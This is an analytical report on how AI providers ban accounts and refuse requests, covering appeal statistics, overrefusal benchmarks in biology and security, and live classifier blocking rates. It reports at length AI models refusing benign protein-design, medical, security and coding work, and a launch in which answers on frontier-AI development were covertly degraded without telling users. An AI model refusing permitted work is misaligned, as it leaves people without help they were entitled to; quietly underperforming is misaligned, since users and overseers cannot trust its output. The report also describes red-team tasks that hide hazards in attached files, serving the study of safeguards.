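The percentages are also inexact. Someone banned in late June may appeal in July, and a pending appeal can't yet count as an overturn. When bans are rising quickly, these lags make both overturn percentages too low. Duplicate appeals would also lower the overturn rate, but Anthropic doesn't say how it counts them. If every appellant in early 2026 had filed twice, the 398,000 appeals would have come from 199,000 accounts, and 21 percent of those would have won.

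### How many of the bans were wrong?

Two simple estimates of Anthropic's wrongful bans rest on assumptions that are unlikely to be true. Dividing overturned bans by total bans gives a rate of 0.37 percent for early 2026, which assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and won. Multiplying all 11.4 million bans by the 10.6 percent appeal success rate gives about 1.2 million wrongful bans, which assumes that users who appealed were typical of everyone Anthropic banned.

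It helps to ask how often wronged users appeal. If reviewers never reinstate a real violator, then

wrongful bans = overturns / (share of wronged users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

With 42,000 overturns, this gives:

| Wronged users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 100% | 63,000 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
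| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 2.4 million | 21% |

The top row uses the correction rate from E-Verify, where about two-thirds of the eligible workers the system stopped got the mistake corrected. That rate is probably too high for a chatbot, because those workers stood to lose a job, while a Claude user with a free account can sign up for ChatGPT in two minutes. The figure is 1.2 million if wrongly banned users appeal no more often than spammers do.

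Social media provides some evidence that wrongly penalized users appeal more often than other penalized users. Since the DSA took effect, platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. When Meta audits random removals, it finds that only about one in ten are wrong. The comparison is loose because the Commission's figure covers many companies besides Meta. But if wrongly banned Anthropic users are also more likely to appeal than other banned users, fewer than 1.2 million bans were wrongful, unless reviewers reject many valid appeals.

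These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because Anthropic doesn't publish how many legitimate accounts it has. If it had 100 million during the half-year (an invented number), 42,000 wrongful bans would be a rate of 0.04 percent and 1.2 million would be 1.2 percent.

A single rate would be hard to use because Anthropic doesn't break its bans down by reason. The total may combine bans on fake accounts, people in unsupported countries and people asking for malware.

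### Why bans rose eightfold

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth* reports that Anthropic's paid subscribers more than doubled in 2026, based on card transactions from about 28 million US consumers. If bans had doubled too, there would have been about 2.9 million in early 2026, which leaves 8.5 million bans that subscriber growth doesn't explain. Free accounts may have grown faster than paid ones, but probably not eightfold in six months.

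Mass-produced fake accounts are the most likely explanation for most of the rest. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, according to Fortune (2026). That is only 0.2 percent of the half-year's bans. But such companies buy access through resellers. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. Fifty networks of that size, each replacing all its accounts ten times in six months, would produce ten million bans.

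The number of networks is a guess, but it shows how a fairly small group of people could account for most of the count. Okta, which sells software for controlling sign-ups, describes a wider gray market in AI accounts, supplied partly by people who register fraudulently to collect free trials and credits.

The reseller network that Anthropic describes mixed the AI companies' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Closing its accounts would also cut off those customers, some of whom may only have wanted cheaper access.

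The appeals don't fit this explanation very well. If the ten million additional bans had all fallen on fake accounts whose operators never appealed, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5 percent of bans. Instead they rose to 398,000, and the appeal rate hardly changed. The resellers may appeal in bulk, since filling out forms is easy to automate, but about 12 percent of the additional appeals succeeded, so they would have had to fool reviewers fairly often.

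A mixture may be more realistic. If 9 million of the bans fell on fake accounts that never appealed, the remaining 2.4 million accounts would have appealed at a rate of 17 percent. Applying the 10.6 percent success rate only to those accounts would give about 250,000 wrongful bans instead of 1.2 million. Knowing how many banned accounts were fake would therefore improve the estimate a great deal, and Anthropic presumably has at least a rough idea.

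Changes in the rules don't explain much of the jump in bans. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as covering only the usage policy, and by January 2026 it had added the terms of service and the region policy. This makes the two halves of 2025 harder to compare, but it can't account for the increase after that because the January wording already applied to the 1.45 million bans in late 2025.

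Child-safety enforcement doesn't explain the jump either. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Even if each report led to a separate ban, those bans would make up about 0.1 percent of the total. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of Anthropic's other cases, including spyware vendors and a network of fake dating apps. These are a poor guide to the remaining bans because the company chose them as its most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

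The next half-year's total may be higher still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports, citing the company's IPO filing, that Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September. Customers whose accounts it limited or closed for breaking its rules had brought in an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. So at least some of the restricted accounts belonged to paying customers rather than people signing up for free trials, though a few large resellers could account for most of that revenue.

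### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI doesn't publish worldwide totals for bans, appeals or overturns. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government data requests and child-safety reports, and links to its DSA reports.

The section on accuracy and possible error in OpenAI's 2024 DSA report gives no error rate for account closures. OpenAI says there that trained staff typically identify the violations behind a closure through manual review, and that its experts regularly check this work. It also reports a 42 percent improvement in how well one of its moderation models separates harmful from harmless material, measured across all possible thresholds on an internal test. This figure can't be converted into a number of wrongly closed accounts.

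Google seems to publish even less about its AI products. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, an anonymous website that tracks disclosures about account restrictions, lists appeal procedures for Google accounts in general but no ban or appeal counts for Google's chatbot. It also lists a November 2025 announcement that Google Ads had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by more than 80 percent. To make that claim, Google must have some way of estimating its mistakes. But without a starting rate, readers can't tell whether incorrect suspensions fell from 10 percent of all suspensions to under 2 percent, or from 1 percent to under 0.2 percent.

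### Complaint data under the Digital Services Act

The DSA could eventually fill some of these gaps, since it requires online services to report their moderation decisions and complaints in a standard format. For now, the reports are a poor source on AI bans. Anthropic's first report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, from May to December 2025, and the company says the EU's templates don't always suit this kind of service.

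In the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI explains that it files warnings under suspensions of service, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so hiding a shared conversation and closing the user's account counts as two actions, even when both are over the same piece of content.

Overturn rates at social media companies are hard to compare with those at AI companies, because social platforms mostly moderate individual posts, which are usually easier to judge than a user's location or intentions. Tumblr approved 42 percent of its EU users' appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47 percent after removing duplicates, according to its owner, Automattic. Anthropic's lower rate, 10.6 percent, could mean that its bans are more accurate or that it is stricter about appeals, and there's no way to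 tell which.

Better data may become available for ChatGPT. The EU has designated it a very large online search engine, a category with stricter obligations that OpenAI must meet by January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI already has to publish a user count, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly ChatGPT search users in the EU over the six months to September 2026. Anthropic's figures lack this kind of denominator. However, the count covers only search, and it measures monthly active users, while bans accumulate over a year. OpenAI also warns against using the number for anything other than the DSA.

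Independent reviewers' decisions would be more informative than companies' decisions about their own bans. The DSA lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the courts, and one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, hears cases about suspended accounts. However, its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the six services it covers (Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube), none of which is an AI chatbot.

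## Benchmark tests of refusals to legitimate requests

Outsiders can test refusals much more easily than account bans, because they can send the same harmless requests to many models and count how often each one refuses. On the same 141 questions about protein design, one model refused 0.1 percent of the time and another refused 94.6 percent.

The method goes back to XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble dangerous ones on the surface, much as a question about killing a computer process resembles one about killing a person. OR-Bench, a much larger benchmark, used the same idea to test 32 models. Weidener and colleagues summarize its results as showing that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Newer benchmarks focus on biology and computer security, where legitimate and harmful work are hardest to tell apart.

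### The same task with three proteins

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on RefusalBench, their benchmark of 47 matched sets of protein-design requests. The benign version in each set names a human protein. The borderline version names a protein from an organism that needs the second-highest biosafety level or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version names a toxin, or a protein from an organism that needs the highest biosafety level or is on the US list of tightly controlled agents. They gave each model every request five times, with an instruction to act as a helpful computational biology research assistant.

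The models together refused 20 percent of the benign requests, 34 percent of the borderline ones and 42 percent of the dual-use ones. But hardly any model was near the average. On the benign requests, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, refused 91.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent. Three other Claude models each refused about a third. The remaining 13 models each refused 6 percent or less.

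Refusals also depended on the task. For human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects how directly someone could use the answer to cause harm. The task mattered less for pathogen proteins, because the models refused 93 percent of all borderline requests and every dual-use request. The antiviral firm near Kuala Lumpur works mainly on pathogen proteins, so it would have found these models nearly useless for design.

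Counting only refusals understates the loss to legitimate users. Another 18 percent of the benign requests got a partial or evasive answer, which is less useful if the user needed the missing part.

### The provider effect

After adjusting for the task and the type of protein, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by answers) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The gap looks smaller when refusal rates are compared directly. Anthropic's models refused 43.8 percent of benign requests, about 3.4 times the others' rate of 12.9 percent. The estimate rests on only four Anthropic models, and accounting for that gives a range of about 6 to 78 for the odds ratio. The developer's home country did not predict refusals, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

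The refusals may come mostly from a filter around Anthropic's models. The judges attributed 99.8 percent of them to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues also varied the instructions accompanying 36 of the prompts. When instructed to refuse if in doubt, Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing almost nothing to refusing 87 percent of requests. Opus 4.7 refused between 94 and 100 percent under every set of instructions.

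This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already refuses 94 percent of requests has little room to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had more room, and its refusal rate on benign requests rose from 42 to 62 percent when the instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, the opposite of what an honest researcher would hope. That result comes from only 12 prompts, but a study of security work found something similar.

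### Why refusal rates misrank models

A model that refuses every request gets the highest refusal rate but is useless. Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculate Youden's J for each model, once with the dual-use requests as the risky prompts and once with the 15 openly harmful ones.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Openly harmful | J, dual-use | J, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
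| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

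Grok ranks first of the 19 by either version of J, and Kimi ranks near the bottom. Using the overall refusal rate as a measure of safety would instead put Kimi first and Grok seventh.

Gemini's position depends almost entirely on which version of J one uses, because it refused 96 percent of the openly harmful prompts but answered most dual-use ones at least partly. Both versions have the weaknesses discussed earlier, since the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research and few attackers would write prompts as openly harmful as the 15 tested.

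The change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 shows how a stricter setting can block legitimate requests. Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them about human proteins. It didn't start answering any that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and openly harmful prompt, so the benchmark couldn't show any benefit from refusing more. Opus 4.7 may be harder to trick than Opus 4.6, but RefusalBench doesn't test that.

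### Hidden toxins and ordinary antivenom

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which work through a task in several steps and can open files and run software. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine tasks adapted from analyses in published research and 46 are "red-team" tasks that look like normal research but hide a hazard, usually in an attached file.

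One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, which antivenom developers might want. A red-team task asks how to produce and purify "the protein in the FASTA file". The request doesn't mention toxins, so the agent has to inspect the sequence in the file to discover that the protein is a toxin.

The agents ran in 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness (the software that gives the model its tools). Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on red-team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks, so its J would be negative, which is worse than if it had blocked requests at random.

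The comparison is deliberately difficult for the safeguards because the routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen" and the red-team tasks avoid them. Real attackers might word their requests less carefully, and most real biology requests contain fewer alarming words. Still, the results show that a filter can block a request from an antivenom developer and allow one from someone who names the toxin in an attachment.

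Configurations that refused more hidden hazards also tended to refuse more legitimate work, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This is the pattern we would expect if developers differed mainly in how much risky-sounding text they tolerate. But the 16 configurations include only ten models from four companies, and eight of the configurations use Claude, so the correlation could largely reflect differences between a few companies' policies.

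### What a filter hides

Wintermute and colleagues examined the record of each run to see what had stopped it. They counted a filter refusal if the provider's system returned its standard block message, and a model refusal if the agent worked on the task and then declined. Filters caused most refusals in most configurations. For GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40 percent of routine tasks and the model declined 4 percent.

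GPT-5.5 declined 4 of every 60 routine tasks that reached it, or about 7 percent. These figures don't show how often it would refuse if OpenAI removed the filter, because the blocked tasks never reached the model. Its refusal rate across all the tasks would have been 4 percent if it had accepted every blocked task, about 7 percent if it had declined them at the same rate as the others, and 44 percent if it had declined them all. This is another case of the selective-labels problem, and it matters to a developer considering removing the filter for verified biologists. Only the developer can measure the actual rate, by running the model without the filter.

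There is some evidence that models would have answered questions that safeguards blocked. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 medical exam questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). It refused 305 questions on one exam. Of those responses, 266 were empty, but the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, apparently because the model had started to answer before a safeguard stopped it.

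Letting the model judge for itself can also block legitimate work. Wintermute and colleagues also asked agents to decide whether each task raised a biosecurity concern instead of performing it. GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20 percent of routine tasks, five times as many as when it was asked to perform them, and the filter still blocked another 40 percent. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the red-team tasks, up from 13 percent when they were asked to perform them. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because the filters let so few tasks through.

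### Defenders who sound like attackers

The best evidence on refusals of legitimate security work comes from real requests. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, collected 2,390 prompts from a US college competition where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 percent, for an overall rate of 12.2 percent.

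The models refused 30.5 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload," and 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused nearly 44 percent of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to break into) but none about analyzing logs.

The models more often refused students who said they were authorized. They refused 21.8 percent of prompts with phrases like "blue team" (the defenders), compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Those prompts may have involved more sensitive tasks, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote them without the claims of authorization, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. The models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too, in which case honest users can't avoid these refusals by explaining more.

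A program counted refusals crudely, by searching the responses for phrases such as "I'm unable to." In a check of 200 responses, it labeled 50 percent as refusals, while human reviewers labeled 35 percent. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the overall rate of 12.2 percent is an upper limit, but it may not be. The published agreement figures imply that the program wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5 real refusals. The sample must have contained a far larger share of flagged responses than the full set. If half the sample came from the flagged responses and half from the rest, the corrected overall rate would be about 12.3 percent, because refusals missed among the many unflagged responses would offset the false alarms.

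Those three models date from 2024. In tests of newer ones, models refused offensive security tasks far more often than defensive ones. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer gave models 39 hacking puzzles in a sealed environment and 31 questions about investigating past attacks, with three attempts at each. Fable 5 refused all 117 puzzle attempts and 5 of the 93 attempts at the investigation questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the puzzle attempts and none of the investigation ones. The puzzles couldn't hurt anyone, but they require the same skills as professional penetration testing, which Anthropic deliberately blocks on Fable 5.

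Kassianik and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.6 runs after their account passed the lowest level of OpenAI's verified-access program. Sol's success rate on the puzzles rose from 9 to 87 percent. An increase this large suggests that verification can restore most of the performance that professionals lose to filters. But Sol's score on the defensive questions fell from 91 to 79 percent over the same period. Verification is unlikely to have caused that drop, so something else probably changed as well.

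Models can also refuse because of a detail they could have checked. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using harmless practice websites that ran on a local machine but had the web addresses of real organizations, in sectors such as health care and government. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request to test these sites, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13 percent. An agent could have discovered that the address led to a practice site, but a model that goes only by the address has good reason to refuse.

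By November 2026, the strictest models had stopped helping with some fairly low-risk work. *CyberDualEval* (2026) includes 157 lower-risk requests for a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a software flaw. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three other OpenAI models refused all 157. These five models complied with 38 to 72 percent of the requests they should have accepted by the benchmark's standard, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each refused ten requests or fewer.

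Results also vary between versions of one developer's models. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents searched for flaws in mobile apps, and Anthropic's safeguards interrupted 25 percent of the runs with Opus 4.8 and 42 percent with Opus 5. OpenAI's models had no such interruptions, though they ran in a different harness.

### Refusals in tests of something else

Some of the most useful evidence on refusals of legitimate requests comes from research on other topics. The researchers didn't choose prompts to provoke a filter, so their results are less likely to exaggerate the problem.

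Okonkwo and colleagues used eight benchmarks to compare the medical ability of AI models, including Fable 5. Fable 5 refused 17 percent of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam, 20 percent of questions about published research and 99 percent of a set on diagnosing rare diseases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none of these. Most of the refused licensing questions covered basic science. Many of the refused rare-disease cases described children with inherited metabolic disorders, and a list of a sick child's symptoms seems unlikely to help someone make a weapon.

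Fable 5 still refused 91 percent of the rare-disease questions it had refused before, even after they were reworded. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that refused requests went to a weaker model, which is expected on the API unless users set up that fallback themselves. The researchers asked each question only once in its original form, so an individual refusal might not recur, but chance can't explain 1,115 refusals out of 1,122 rare-disease cases.

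Falling back to another model after a refusal doesn't always help. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes a task that every Claude model in the study refused.

In October 2026, Saban, Bannur and colleagues published *GlobeBench* (2026), which asks models to predict how software will respond to a command. Its 1,632 tasks involve code, office tools, games, mathematics and dialogue. Four Claude models refused a large share of them, nearly always because of the safeguards against cyber harm:

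| Model | Tasks refused | Share of 1,632 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 41% |

No other provider's safeguards blocked any of the tasks. The newer versions in each line did much better, but a filter that blocks two in five of these tasks still seems badly adjusted for this work. The refusals also distort comparisons of ability. Opus 5.5 solved 26 percent of all the tasks but about 45 percent of those it answered, which is not far below GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent on the full set. The tasks Opus 5.5 answered may have been easier, however.

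Harmless formatting can trigger a block. When *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gave Fable 5.1 strings of forty digits, the system refused 44 percent of requests with spaces between the digits and none of those without spaces. The system labeled the refusals as cybersecurity. Repeat tests in November produced no refusals, so Anthropic may have fixed the problem. Opus 5.5 refused so many questions about choices under risk that *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) left it out of the analysis, while Opus 5 refused none.

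Some refusals affect people who are trying to prevent harm. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of 100 harmless sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. A laboratory using it to screen this set would have had to check nearly half the sequences another way.

Sonnet 5 refuses a much smaller share of harmless requests on other subjects. *TenetBench* (2026) tests models on requests that conflict with professional codes of ethics, each paired with a harmless version. Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 conflicting requests outright but 7 of the 279 harmless ones, or 2.5 percent. No other model in the test refused more than 8 of the harmless requests. High refusal rates in biology and security therefore don't show that a model refuses too much in general.

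Evidence on the newest models is still limited. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as controllers of laboratory and household robots. The safest models showed some overcaution on tasks without a hazard. In one laboratory scenario, both GPT models declined a preliminary task meant to be routine, and Alt had to exclude 40 runs because the hazard never arose.

### How reliable the rates are

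Most of these studies use software to decide what counts as a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared seven automated judges with human labels on 2,250 responses to XSTest prompts. The best one agreed with the humans 95.1 percent of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 97.9 percent of the time. That sounds excellent, but the best judge also mistook 5.8 percent of the other responses for refusals. By its count, a model that never refused anything would have a refusal rate of about 6 percent. Such errors hardly affect a finding that a model refuses 77 percent of benign requests, but they can make a finding of 3 percent meaningless. (The judges in RefusalBench must have made fewer such errors on benign prompts, since they found no refusals at all for four models.)

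AI judges can also make large errors. When Weidener and colleagues varied the instructions, one of their three AI judges labeled 58 percent of the responses it judged as non-responsive, although many were long technical answers. Counting that label as a refusal would have raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no instructions from 15 percent to 93 percent. Simple word searches can produce false matches. *MobileCybench* had to avoid searching for "refused" because computers routinely report "connection refused" when a network link fails.

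Whether a model should refuse is also often debatable. Wintermute and colleagues write that their routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" ones that an ideal agent should never refuse. A developer could reasonably want its model to refuse some of them, so the 7 to 74 percent range is an upper limit on wrongful refusals. The benign requests in RefusalBench are much harder to object to, since they concern human proteins with no known biosecurity risk.

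Several of the researchers may also have an interest in the results, since companies that use AI for biology would generally benefit from fewer refusals. Weidener and colleagues all work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, and most of the BioSecBench-Refusal team whose employers are listed work at LatchBio or American Wetware. That possible conflict of interest matters less for RefusalBench because anyone can rerun its 141 published prompts. LatchBio has released only two of the 107 BioSecBench-Refusal tasks, for biosecurity reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the routine ones are as ordinary as they sound. It helps that Okonkwo's university-based team also found high refusal rates in biomedicine, using different questions and a newer model.

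Even if perfectly accurate, these rates wouldn't measure how often models refuse ordinary users, because most people never send such requests. However, Opus 4.7 could have refused three out of four requests from a protein designer.

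## Blocking rates measured on live model traffic

A developer can measure how often a filter interrupts ordinary work by testing it on real user traffic. Anthropic seems to have published more of these measurements than OpenAI or Google, but they are easy to misread. For example, when Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that its filters interrupted under 5 percent of sessions, while one outside tester found that they interrupted nearly every biology question.

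### From 5,000 conversations to a month of traffic

In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported testing an early filter on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.59 points, assuming the filter could only add refusals.

A sample of that size is too small to measure the blocking rate of a filter that rarely fires. At a blocking rate of 0.05 percent, 5,000 conversations would contain 2.5 blocks on average, and about one sample in twelve would contain none.

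Anthropic therefore tested a later filter on live traffic in the month-long silent run described earlier, logging what the filter would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in false positives, but they don't report reading a random sample of the flagged conversations to see how many were harmless. Reading 400 would give that share to within about five percentage points.

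Their system has two stages, mainly to save money. A *probe*, which is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes, scores every exchange and adds almost no computation. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier built from a small Claude model also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. During the trial, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05 percent. The second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The 5.5 percent measures how often the system needs the extra computation, and counting it as wrongful blocking would overstate the harm about a hundredfold.

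The system checks an answer while the model is still writing it, so one mistaken score can cut off the rest. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, or pieces of words, so that a single alarming word in a harmless paragraph is less likely to stop the response.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent. They also report that their own version of the older type of filter refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. Compared with that figure, the new system cut refusals by only about a third. Two intermediate versions refused less than the new system, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent.

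These rates depend partly on where the researchers chose to set the threshold. For the earlier versions, they set it so that the main classifier would flag 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. A developer can lower almost any filter's flag rate by raising the threshold, so a low rate is impressive only if the filter still catches misuse. The new system apparently does, since people paid to attack it found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt than in any earlier version.

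The average also doesn't show which users get blocked. If 1 request in 200 touched on the weapons-related subjects that the filter looks for, and the system refused only such requests, it would refuse 10 percent of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they don't give the rate.

Google's separate error rates for its Gemini probes deal with part of this problem, but they come from assembled test sets, so they don't show what share of live Gemini traffic Google blocks.

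### Fable 5's first three days

The 0.05 percent figure comes from the silent run described above, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ended five months before Fable 5 came out. It is not the blocking rate for Fable 5, though people have repeated it as if it were. The run covered only weapons-related questions, while Fable 5 also has filters for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competing one) and some AI development.

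The closest equivalent for Fable 5 is the figure Anthropic gave at launch on June 9, 2026, when it said the model's safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5 percent of sessions. This figure counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If each session had ten requests and blocks were independent, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.5 percent of requests, ten times the rate in the silent run.

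Blocks aren't independent, though, and counting sessions can also understate what users lose. If the filter blocks the third of twenty messages and the user never switches back to Fable 5, the weaker model writes 18 of the answers, but the session still counts only once.

The figure also came from early data, since Anthropic published it the day the public got access. The early users included companies such as Stripe, which tested the model on a very large codebase and had little reason to ask it about viruses. A university hospital would probably have had a much higher rate.

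*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers used other denominators. Artificial Analysis ran its usual set of economically useful tasks and saw fallbacks mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, looked at biology and cybersecurity separately.

| Unit counted | Share that fell back or got a refusal |
|---|---|
| Sessions in Anthropic's early data | Under 5% |
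| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index | About 8% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These results are compatible. If 2 percent of sessions involve biology and the filter interrupts nearly all of them, biology adds about 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

Users and journalists quickly found blocks that looked absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" and being downgraded to Claude Opus 4.8. The tech news site Silicon Canals complained that the model couldn't explain what a prion is without a downgrade. Claburn (2026) reported that even a greeting could be refused, in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Rob T. Lee, research chief at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that the model had rerouted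 his routine work on detecting and responding to attacks.

Such reports can't show how common the problem was, because articles don't cover questions that got a normal answer. They do help distinguish errors that followed from Anthropic's policy from errors that no one intended. Anthropic chose to launch with almost all biology blocked, so the block on the protein question was predictable. The block on "hello" can't have been intended, though stored memory or a file may have set off the classifiers instead of the greeting. The protein question got a normal answer within a day or two, which suggests that at least some of these errors were easy to fix and that Anthropic could have caught them before launch.

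Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, conceded part of the complaint, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### Why Anthropic accepted the errors

Anthropic gave its fullest defense two months later in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which argues that harmful and beneficial biology often involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. A well-resourced attacker can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic's tests also indicated that Fable 5 could give such an attacker help that was unavailable elsewhere.

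It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, including for the many users who never ask about biology.

This is a fairly strong argument. In June, a biologist's realistic alternative to a Fable 5 that blocked some questions was not having Fable 5, and questions blocked in the app still got an answer from Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's best generally available model. The biologist was no worse off than the week before the launch, apart from the annoyance and any money spent on a subscription for the new model. The argument weakens the longer a broad filter stays in place, since a better one might have become possible by then. It also assumes the risk estimate is right, which outsiders can't easily check.

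Anthropic also now requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models, partly to identify false positives. This should help because, without stored conversations, staff could count blocks but couldn't read a sample of them. Business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing lose that arrangement on these models.

### Limits that users couldn't see

Most Fable 5 blocks came with a notice. At launch, however, if the system detected a request about developing frontier AI models, such as work on the infrastructure for training a large model, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the model less effective and didn't tell the user.

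Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic. It also expected them to affect fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations, according to the original wording quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). These numbers imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If the affected organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have weakened at least 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still be about 3 percent. Some of these organizations were presumably the rivals Anthropic wanted to slow down, so these percentages aren't false-positive rates.

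Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, and adds that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson also cited national security, giving the example of adversaries who might use Claude to optimize their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

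Anthropic kept the safeguard hidden partly to limit false positives. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic expected it to produce very few false positives.

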